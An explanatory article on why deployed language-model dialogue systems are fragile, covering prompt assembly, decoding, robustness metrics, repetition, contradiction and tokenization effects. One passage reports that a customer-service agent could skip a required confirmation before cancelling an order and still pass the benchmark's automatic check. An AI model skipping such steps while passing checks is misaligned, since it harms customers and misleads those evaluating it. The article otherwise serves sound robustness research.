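# The fragility of neural language models and dialogue systems in production

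## How a deployed dialogue system works, and what fragility means

A dialogue system is software that converses with people, usually to help them with a task such as understanding a bill or moving a booking. Many companies now build theirs around a neural language model, which is a large network of numerical weights that developers train on huge amounts of text. Given a passage, the model computes scores for what might come next. A system is in production once real customers use it. Fragility is the tendency of a system that did well in testing to fail in production after a change that ought to make no difference, such as when a customer misspells a word, asks the usual question forty messages into a conversation, or asks it the day after a software update. These failures can start at several points between the customer's message and the reply.

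### From "cancel my order" to a reply

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "cancel my order" into a chat window. (Over the phone, a speech recogniser would first convert the speech to text.) The model has no record of this customer or the shop's orders. Its output depends on its weights, which stay fixed, and on the text it receives for this call, so the surrounding software first assembles that text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that uses customer support as its running example, lists the usual parts: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, passages from the company's documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of any earlier tool calls. Engineers call the assembled text the prompt or the context.

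The system prompt often contains the company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for customer-service systems, includes such rules for an invented retailer. Before cancelling an order, the system must verify the customer's identity and check that the order's status is "pending". The customer must confirm the order number and give one of two accepted reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". A refund to a gift card then arrives immediately, while a refund to any other payment method takes five to seven business days.

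Documents can enter the prompt in two ways. In the customer-service workflow that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, ordinary code searches the company's list of frequently asked questions and gives the model the best matches. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's live support agent whose permanent context holds only an index of the documents. The model itself writes the search query, and the search tool looks for that exact string within single lines of text, ignoring capitals. A query for "refund" would miss a line that uses "money back" instead, so wording can matter even before the model starts its answer.

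A program called a tokenizer next cuts the whole prompt into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers and, layer by layer, mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so that the list at the last position, *h*, reflects the whole prompt. For each token *i* in the vocabulary the model also has a learned list of numbers *wᵢ* and a learned constant *bᵢ*. The raw score of that token as the next one, its logit, is

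$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. For a vocabulary of *K* tokens and a temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which the context reads "refund order please" and the vocabulary has just four entries, each standing for a next step:

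| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but it changes how much more probable the top token is than the runner-up. The margin, the difference between the two highest logits, is 1.15 here. The ratio of the two tokens' softmax probabilities is *e*^(margin/*T*), which is about ten at *T* = 0.5, three at *T* = 1 and less than two at *T* = 2.

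The software then picks a token. It can sample, which means drawing a pseudo-random number and choosing each token as often as its probability dictates. At *T* = 1, the toy system would then pass the customer to a human about one time in five, even though looking up the order scores highest. Or it can always take the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Most software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, because applying the formula would mean dividing by zero. Even this does not guarantee identical answers to identical requests on a busy server. Under greedy decoding, a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 10 give the same token, but with the smaller margin a tiny shift in the logits is enough to put another token on top.

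The software appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the output is complete, so an early token affects everything after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. The same arithmetic applies to what customers can type. Most of those strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test one by one.

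The finished output may be a sentence for the customer. It may also be a tool call, a short structured text such as `{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`, which the software recognises and executes. A model that acts through tools in this way, as well as replying, is an agent. Under the rules of the *τ-bench* retailer, which allow one tool call at a time and no reply to the customer alongside it, a cancellation might go like this:

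1. The agent asks for the customer's email address.
2. It calls a tool that finds the account.
3. It calls another that lists the customer's orders.
4. It calls a third that returns the status of the order in question.
5. It asks the customer to confirm the order and the reason.
6. It calls `cancel_pending_order`.
7. It tells the customer when the refund will arrive.

Each step is a separate model call, and its prompt also includes the results of the previous steps. An error at step 3, such as choosing the wrong one of two recent orders, carries through to step 6 unless the customer notices it at step 5.

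Code around the model catches some of its mistakes. In the bank's agent that Stoianov and colleagues describe, this code rejects a tool call with invalid arguments and returns a hint about what to try instead. It also refuses a third identical call and stops the run after sixteen model requests. A run ends with an answer, a clarifying question, a handoff to a human, or an exit to general routing when the customer has changed the subject. This agent can only read records, so a request to change one would go to a human. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes tighter control, where code enforces limits on clarifying questions and the rules for handing a customer over.

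Other rules exist only as sentences in the prompt, such as the retailer's rule that the agent must get an explicit yes before it cancels. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this confirmation and still pass their automatic check. A rule in code holds however the customer phrases the request, but a rule in the prompt is more text for the model to process, and it works only to the extent that it shifts the logits the right way in that conversation.

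### How earlier systems differed

The GUS travel planner of 1977 introduced the frame, a form with named slots for the system to fill. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, credit GUS with a design that dominated the industry for over thirty years. In a pipeline of this kind, a classifier would label "cancel my order" with an intent, a second module would look for an order number and find none, a tracker would record the gap, a dialogue policy would choose to ask for the number, and a template would supply the sentence. The bank's agent replaced a bot of roughly this type, in which classifiers and text patterns steered customers along fixed branches to prewritten answers. Such systems also fail when a customer's words fall outside the patterns, but engineers can look for the module at fault and, according to the survey *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025), easily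 replace it on its own. From about 2014 to 2019, researchers also built sequence-to-sequence networks, in which an encoder turns the conversation into numbers and a decoder generates the reply token by token. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested one trained on a million technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. It produced text in much the same loop as current models, but it learned its one task from transcripts and had no system prompt where its operator could write rules.

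### Robustness, consistency and two opposite errors

Testers check whether a system is fragile by using perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input made to see whether the output changes. For example, a tester might change "cancel my order" to "cancle my order". This perturbation is meaning-preserving, since the right response stays the same. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter. A robust shop assistant cancels the order whether the customer writes "cancel my order" or "I don't want this order any more". Consistency is how far repeated runs on an identical input give the same outcome. If five customers in the same position all send "cancel my order", a consistent assistant treats them alike.

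Niu and Bansal distinguish two ways a dialogue system can respond wrongly to a change in a message. Over-sensitivity means changing the answer when the meaning has not changed, as when an assistant accepts "cancel my order" but refuses "cancel my order pls". Over-stability means keeping the answer when the meaning has changed, as when a customer writes "don't cancel my order" and the assistant cancels it anyway. They test for over-sensitivity by swapping neighbouring words, dropping function words, paraphrasing and adding grammar mistakes. They test for over-stability by adding a negation or substituting an antonym, such as replacing "install" with "uninstall". Testers need both kinds of edit because a useless assistant that answered every message with the same apology would never show over-sensitivity.

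Whether an edit preserves meaning sometimes depends on the business's rules as well as the language. A customer may mean the same thing by "cancel my order" and "send my order back", but the retailer in *τ-bench* cancels pending orders and accepts returns only on delivered ones. A test that counted the two requests as paraphrases would penalise an assistant for correctly handling them differently.

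The changes can also come from sources other than the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rephrased requests ("cancel my subscription" against "end my plan") from faults, such as a tool that times out, and from harmless changes in the environment, such as a database that returns dates in a new format. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts failures by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the software and tools around the model. Robustness in this sense depends on the whole system, so two companies using the same model can have systems that differ in robustness.

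Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. This ratio is easy to compute, but it can hide changes in individual results. Suppose an assistant completes 80 of 100 requests, and when the requests are reworded, it fails ten of those 80 but completes ten that it had failed before. The ratio is 1, even though the outcome changed for 20 of the 100 requests.

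### Fragility and inability

An assistant is fragile if it can cancel an order when the customer writes "cancel my order" but fails when the customer writes "I'd like to call off my purchase". If it fails with every phrasing, it is incapable of the task. Inability shows up the first time anyone tries the task, while a fragile system can pass that trial and many more. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of raw capability, and their score for consistency of outcome reflects this. For a task with success rate *p* over repeated runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, as do five failures, while four successes give only 0.36. The score measures predictability, so it means little without the success rate.

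There are borderline cases. If an assistant succeeds with one phrasing in fifty, calling it fragile is technically correct and a bit generous.

### Ordinary customers and people looking for a hole

Average-case fragility is the share of ordinary users' messages on which the system fails. Worst-case fragility is whether any input within a permitted range makes the system fail, assuming someone is searching for one. For example, someone might try hundreds of phrasings until one gets a refund on an order that does not qualify.

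Neither figure can be inferred from the other. An assistant may fail in only one ordinary conversation in a thousand, but a person who has found a phrasing that reliably makes it fail can send it every time. If a string of odd characters derails the assistant, the shop learns very little about the service its customers get, because none of them would type it. Studies differ in which failures they cover. Rabanser and colleagues consider natural variation and incidental faults but exclude attacks, while Niu and Bansal set out to address both the imperfect input of real users and intentionally malicious changes.

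### Counting successes over repeated runs

Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It comes from research on programs that write code, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

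$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A benchmark then averages over its tasks.

Say a tester runs the cancellation five times and it works four times. For *k* = 1, both measures equal the plain success rate, 4/5. For *k* = 2, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. For *k* = 3, 4 and 5, pass^k falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while pass@k stays at 1. Squaring the success rate instead would give 0.64 for pass^2, but that estimator is biased. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

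The right measure depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer with good automatic checks can generate ten versions of a function and discard nine, losing only a little time. But when an assistant wrongly cancels a customer's order, the customer has to deal with the result.

Comparing the measures also helps distinguish inability from inconsistency. Suppose two assistants each complete 80% of requests, spread evenly over five kinds of task. The first always completes four of the kinds and never the fifth, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any request. The first assistant scores 0.8 on both pass@5 and pass^5. The second scores above 0.999 on pass@5 but only about 0.33 on pass^5. A shop using the first assistant can send the fifth kind of request to its human staff and rely on the assistant for the rest, but a shop using the second can't safely leave any kind of request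 to it.

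## Dull, repetitive and contradictory replies in early neural dialogue systems

The sequence-to-sequence chatbots of the 2010s could write fluent sentences but were poor at conversation. They gave the same dull reply to very different messages, got stuck repeating themselves, contradicted themselves, and often answered much the same way regardless of what had been said earlier. Researchers traced several of these faults to maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the text that came next in the training data.

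### Generic replies

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Given the input "what is your name", its top-scoring reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91 (closer to zero is more probable), compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". On film dialogue, four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contain "I don't know".

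*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes the problem to dull replies being much alike, while interesting ones differ from each other. Suppose 90% of people answer a question with a name, spread evenly over a thousand names, and 1% say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 0.09%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply, about eleven times as likely as any one name. Even if a model learned these proportions perfectly, a search for the most probable reply would still return "I don't know".

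Li and colleagues therefore changed how the system chose its reply. For a message *S*, they looked for the reply *T* that maximises

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

where *p*(*T*) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that would fit anywhere. With λ = 1, this is the mutual information between message and reply. To see the effect, take the two real scores above and suppose that, with no message given, "I don't know" scores −1.5 and "My name is Robert" scores −3.5. With λ = 0.5, the dull reply gets −0.91 + 0.75 = −0.16 and the name gets −1.55 + 1.75 = 0.20, so the name wins. Any λ above 0.32 would do it.

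Subtracting log *p*(*T*) also penalised good grammar, because fluent English is probable whatever the message, so the researchers had to limit the penalty to the first few words. They also tried a second version, which generates a long list of candidates in the ordinary way and then favours those from which a model can best guess the original message. On film dialogue, the first version raised the number of distinct word pairs from 1.4% to 6.6% of the number of words generated. On 1,000 Twitter conversations, human judges modestly preferred the second version's replies, but they had been told to favour specific replies, which the method also selects for.

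Recent complaints are about sameness across whole answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used a similarity measure on which unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto word for word.

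Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, but time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither study has a matching set of human answers, so it is still unclear whether models' answers are more uniform than people's. Uniformity matters less in customer service than in poetry, since customers who ask when their refund will arrive should all get the same answer.

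### Repetition loops

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, continue the openings of web pages. For each of several methods of choosing tokens, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and they counted a passage as looping if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so a low figure means predictable text.

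| Way of choosing tokens | Passages that loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (keeps the 16 most probable partial texts) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears in the context. Once the repeated phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it and gets stuck in a loop. Sampling from the full vocabulary avoids the loop but often produces nonsense, because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each very improbable, add up to a real chance of picking one.

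Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and samples from the set. In the toy refund example at a temperature of 1, the three most probable next steps total 0.981, so with *p* = 0.95 the system would never select the fourth, `deny_request`. The set shrinks to one or two tokens when one dominates and can grow to hundreds when many continuations are reasonable.

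In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues thought that changing the decoding method did not fix the cause of repetition. A model that gives loops a high probability has learned the wrong probabilities, and they blamed the training objective. They added a second term to it, a penalty of −log(1 − *p*(*c*)) for every token *c* that has already appeared and is not the correct next one. The penalty is 0.01 when the model gives that token a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. In a further stage of training, the model writes its own continuations and incurs the penalty for any sequence of words it repeats.

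Their baseline was a network trained on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.6% in human text. Using both kinds of penalty together reduced this to 5.8%, with a small loss in predictive accuracy (perplexity rose from 25.64 to 26.72). Crowdworkers chose the new model's text over the baseline's 82% of the time. They chose it over text produced with nucleus sampling 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, although a smaller group of language researchers clearly preferred it. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, later found that loops correlate strongly with repetition in the training data, and argued that unlikelihood training works because it penalises that repetition.

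Loops have since appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all of them looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family, and models trained to imitate a stronger model looped far more than the model they imitated. The models tested were fairly small, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial ones. But an operator who lowers the temperature to make an assistant more predictable may also cause it to loop.

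### Self-contradiction

One early neural chatbot answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and then "what do you do?" with "i'm a doctor". *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) uses this exchange to introduce the problem of contradictory replies. Each answer is a probable reply to its question, and maximum-likelihood training includes no check that the two agree. Researchers tried giving chatbots a persona, a handful of sentences such as "I have a dog", which was a forerunner of the system prompt. The chatbots still contradicted themselves, and *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) attributes this to the likelihood objective and the lack of an explicit consistency check.

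The 2018 study supplied such a check, a classifier trained on about 310,000 pairs of sentences labelled according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier lowered the ranking of candidate replies that contradicted the chatbot's persona. In a test about possessions, where ten of the 31 candidate replies were contradictions, the chatbot's top choice contradicted its persona 32.5% of the time without the classifier and 9.0% with it. The gain was smaller in live conversations, where people marked about 25% of the chatbot's messages as contradictory without the classifier and 16% with it.

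Personas cover only facts about the speaker. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) set out to catch contradictions of any kind. They collected 17,713 examples by asking crowdworkers to continue existing conversations in a way that contradicted something said earlier. They trained one detector to read the whole conversation and another to compare the last message with each of the same speaker's earlier messages. On human-written test conversations, the whole-conversation detector scored 96.9% and the pairwise detector 93.2%. On conversations with real chatbots, their scores fell to 70.0% and 84.7%.

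A further test explains the drop. Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, so that the correct answer became "no contradiction". The whole-conversation detector got only 34.4% of these cases right. It had learned what crowdworkers' contradictions tend to look like and was over-stable, usually still predicting a contradiction after the conflicting messages were removed.

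They then used the pairwise detector to choose among candidate replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights. With one sampling method, the detector's own count of contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1%. Human judges saw a fall from 31.8% to 25.6%. The detector had picked the replies that it would later grade, so its own figure was bound to look good. (The human percentages are not natural rates either, because the researchers chose conversations so that half of them had ended in a contradiction.)

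Recent work offers less evidence on how often current models contradict themselves in ordinary use. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) still lists contradiction and repetition as common faults in long conversations. Contradictions also remain hard to detect. *VISTA* (2025), a method that breaks replies into claims and verifies each one, missed many contradictions when the checking model was not given the full conversation. Adding the conversation raised GPT-5's F1 score by 61 points. F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of reported contradictions that are real. An operator who checks each reply on its own would therefore miss many of the contradictions that customers notice.

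### Neglect of the conversation history

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, damaged the earlier part of a conversation and measured how much worse a model became at predicting the real next reply. They did this in ten ways. Five changed whole messages: shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping the first, dropping the last, or keeping only the last. The other five changed the words within every message: shuffling them, reversing their order, or removing all the nouns, all the verbs or 30% of all words. If a model depends on the information destroyed, the perplexity of the correct reply should rise.

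Perplexity mostly rose very little. On a collection of everyday conversations, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) had a perplexity of 28.73, and shuffling the words of every message raised it by 0.15. For an older recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, the increase was 3.37. In one example, a shopper asks where to find a silk coat and the assistant points the way. A recurrent model gave "How much is it?" as the next line, whether or not the words of every message were shuffled.

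One exception was an artificial restaurant-booking task, where shuffling the messages raised the recurrent network's perplexity from 1.28 to about 45, showing that it did use their order. The transformer's perplexity rose by only 0.38. A small rise may simply mean that the next reply was easy to predict without the history. For example, "How much is it?" suits any conversation in a shop. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) tested the effect of order in training and found similar results. Models trained on shuffled conversations scored at most 2% below those trained on ordered ones, averaged over tests of what they had learned. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) tried to fix the problem by building Sankar and colleagues' edits into training.

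The innocent explanation has since gained support. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and removed most of what the assistant had said, either cutting each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary or keeping only the latest exchange. Four current models often answered just as well with about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of users' follow-up messages made sense on their own. The researchers also found that a model can rely too heavily on its earlier replies, carrying an error or an invented fact from one into later ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) investigates whether this contributes to current models' loss of accuracy over many turns, by altering one past reply at a time and replaying the user's messages.

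### Edits that should and should not change the reply

Sankar and colleagues tested only changes that destroyed information. A year earlier, Niu and Bansal had tested two models trained on the Ubuntu chats for both over-sensitivity and over-stability. VHRED was a sequence-to-sequence network that encoded a conversation message by message. Reranking-RL had extra training that penalised replies that would also suit a randomly chosen conversation, much like the mutual-information formula. Niu and Bansal compared each model's replies with the human's original replies, computing separate F1 scores for technical verbs, such as "install", and technical nouns.

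The table gives VHRED's scores for verbs, out of 100. Without any edit it scored 5.94, which was then better than published results.

| Edit | Should the reply change? | Score on edited chats | Same, after training on such edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 6.47 |
| Function words dropped | No | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Words replaced by paraphrases | No | 5.38 | 6.39 |
| Whole messages paraphrased by a network | No | 4.25 | 5.89 |
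| Grammar errors added | No | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| Negation added | Yes | 6.06 | 5.01 |
| Antonym substituted | Yes | 5.85 | 5.43 |

Paraphrasing whole messages hurt performance most, lowering VHRED's score by over a quarter. Some of that drop may be justified, since human raters gave the paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 for faithfulness and noted that they sometimes left information out. Reranking-RL also did worst on these paraphrases. It was robust to dropped function words but not to swapped ones, while the reverse was true of VHRED.

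A good model's F1 score should fall after a negation or antonym is introduced, because the original reply is no longer right. Neither model's score changed significantly, but F1 is a coarse measure when scores are this low, and the wording of the replies did change. Niu and Bansal also measured how similar in meaning each new reply was to the old one, on a scale where 1 means the same. For VHRED, similarity was 0.69 after a negation and 0.71 after a harmless word swap, so the model reacted about as much to one as to the other.

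A third model, DynoNet, played a game in which two bots each hold a private list and must find the one entry they share by exchanging messages and making guesses. They normally succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the messages with random ones, the bots still succeeded 82% of the time, largely by guessing. When only the names of list items were left in place, they succeeded 95% of the time. The language around the names had no measurable effect on success, which the normal success rate alone would not have shown.

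The last column of the table shows results after adversarial training, which means training on the edited inputs. For harmless edits, Niu and Bansal paired the edited conversation with the original reply. For negations and antonyms, they penalised the model unless the edit made the original reply at least about 10% less probable. Both methods worked on new examples of the same edits. Training on all the harmless edits together also raised VHRED's score on unedited conversations from 5.94 to 6.74, and human judges preferred the new model's replies in 49% of comparisons and the old model's in 28%. Training on negations brought no such gain, and judges preferred the old model slightly more often, 41% to 34%.

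Niu and Bansal found a simpler remedy for grammar errors that required no special training. They split rare words into pieces, as current tokenizers do, so that "cakes" became "cake" and "s", and a missing ending no longer produced an entirely different token. Grammar errors then had almost no effect on VHRED's performance, and the model used about a quarter of its original vocabulary. Sensitivity to paraphrase has been harder to remove, and Rabanser and colleagues still include reworded requests in their 2026 tests of agents.

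## Why a small change in the input can change the answer

A human reads "cancle my order" as a misspelling of "cancel my order", but a language model receives a different sequence of tokens and so computes slightly different logits throughout the reply. Usually the same token still has the highest logit. If two tokens were nearly tied, however, the model may choose the other one, which then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Experiments support each of these steps. Researchers are less certain why training leaves models so sensitive. The usual explanation is that models learn shortcuts, but this has been confirmed only in particular cases.

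### A typo changes the tokens

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from single bytes by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rarer strings, including most misspellings, stay in pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The network begins with a learned list of numbers for each token, so swapping two letters replaces the numbers for "doctor" with those for two or three fragments. Later layers must then recover the intended word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

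Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) collected these examples in *TokSuite* and measured how much the choice of tokenizer matters. They trained 14 models of about a billion weights each, with the same design, data sources and starting weights, so that only the tokenizer differed. They asked the models easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, in versions that native speakers of five languages had altered in realistic ways. The models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy on average, depending on the tokenizer. The most robust tokenizer, TokenMonster, tends to cut a word the same way whether or not it is capitalised or follows a space. Making the model larger helped only a little. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion weights lost 26%, 26% and 22% respectively.

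But the same experiment suggests that fragments are only part of the problem. ByT5's tokenizer, one of the 14 tested, treats every byte as a token, so "doctro" differs from "doctor" in just two positions. Its model still lost 17% of its accuracy on English typos, slightly more than the average of 15%, while the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost only 8%. These figures are rough because there were so few questions. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the 14 models fail, although both are ordinary words with their own tokens.

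A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, randomly split correctly spelled text into smaller tokens than usual. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. This disrupts the input far more than one typo, which breaks up a single word. So fragmentation does cause errors, but models can often perform well despite it.

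The tolerance seems to come from instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on requests paired with good responses. Models without this training treated the odd tokens as misspellings and produced misspelled nonsense. The standard way of splitting text into tokens is also not always the best. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right raised its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

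*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which the tokenizer splits no words. This is weaker evidence, because the words that tokenizers split (such as "Ostriches", which becomes four pieces) are rarer, so a model may know less about them.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for the repair process in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked models to name a word from its definition, then inserted a stray character into the definition. "Young" became "youneg", which the tokenizer split into "you" and "neg". To separate the effect of the typo from that of the extra token, they also tested the correct spelling split into "y" and "oung". They then identified the 0.5% of neurons (individual units in the network) that responded most specifically to typos. Switching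 these off in a small Gemma 2 model lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had no such effect. It also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%. The neurons evidently help with typos, but they also help process word forms more generally.

Training only partly removes the effect of splitting a prompt into tokens in an unusual way. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and measured how much an unusual split changed the activations at the prompt's last position. Over training, the effect shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the final layer, and typos showed the same pattern. Some of this growth may reflect only a change in scale, because the final layer just rescales the previous layer's output. Still, a difference remained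 in the final activations, from which the model computes its logits.

### Near ties

A small edit to the input can change the model's top choice for the next token if the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is small enough. If the edit moves every logit by less than half the margin, the top token stays the same, because its logit falls by less than half the margin and any rival's rises by less than half. If some logits move by half the margin or more, the top token may change.

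Take two leading tokens with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. Considering only these two, the first has a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.9}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525$$

and the second has about 0.475. The margin is 0.1, so the choice is safe only if neither logit moves by 0.05 or more. An edit that lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, a relative shift of 0.2, gives 1.9 and 2.0, and the probabilities trade places. If the system samples at a temperature of 1, this makes little difference, since each token still comes up about half the time. Under greedy decoding, it reverses the choice every time. The same shift would do nothing in the toy refund example, where `lookup_order` led by 1.15 and would still lead by 0.95.

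The half-margin rule gives a guarantee but doesn't predict when a reversal will happen. An edit that raised every logit by 5 would break the rule's condition but wouldn't change the output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that a reversal happens exactly when some rival token's logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves the half-margin rule and extends it to a whole reply, showing that the two replies are identical if the margin at every step is more than twice the largest change in any logit.

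The best evidence that small disturbances change answers at near ties comes from disturbances even smaller than a typo, such as rounding differences on servers. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) checked margins at 18,689 positions and found no case where two replies first diverged at a margin above 0.375. Compressing a model to save memory is also a small disturbance, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that a median of 87% of the resulting reversals were swaps between the top two tokens.

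In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Sindiramutty (2026) trained a model with a penalty for small margins. On grade-school maths problems, reversals from rounding fell by 35%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining reversals happened at margins as narrow as before. All of this evidence supports the margin argument for very small disturbances. A reworded prompt probably moves the logits much further, which would put tokens with wider margins at risk too.

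### How an edit reaches the logits

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why prompts with the same meaning don't end up with the same logits. If two prompts give the network internal states that differ by Δ*h*, then for small differences the change in the log-probability of a token has a ceiling:

$$|\Delta \log p| \;\le\; \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

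The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes with the state, and the second is the distance between the two states. Liu and Chu found that in an image classifier, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together as they passed through the layers. In language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart. In a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights, the distance between them grew from near zero to about 70. When Liu and Chu made the two states identical at a chosen layer, the outputs became less sensitive to wording.

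Liu and Chu also found that, on open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced a few words. They attribute this to tokenization, since a typo breaks a word into new tokens while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

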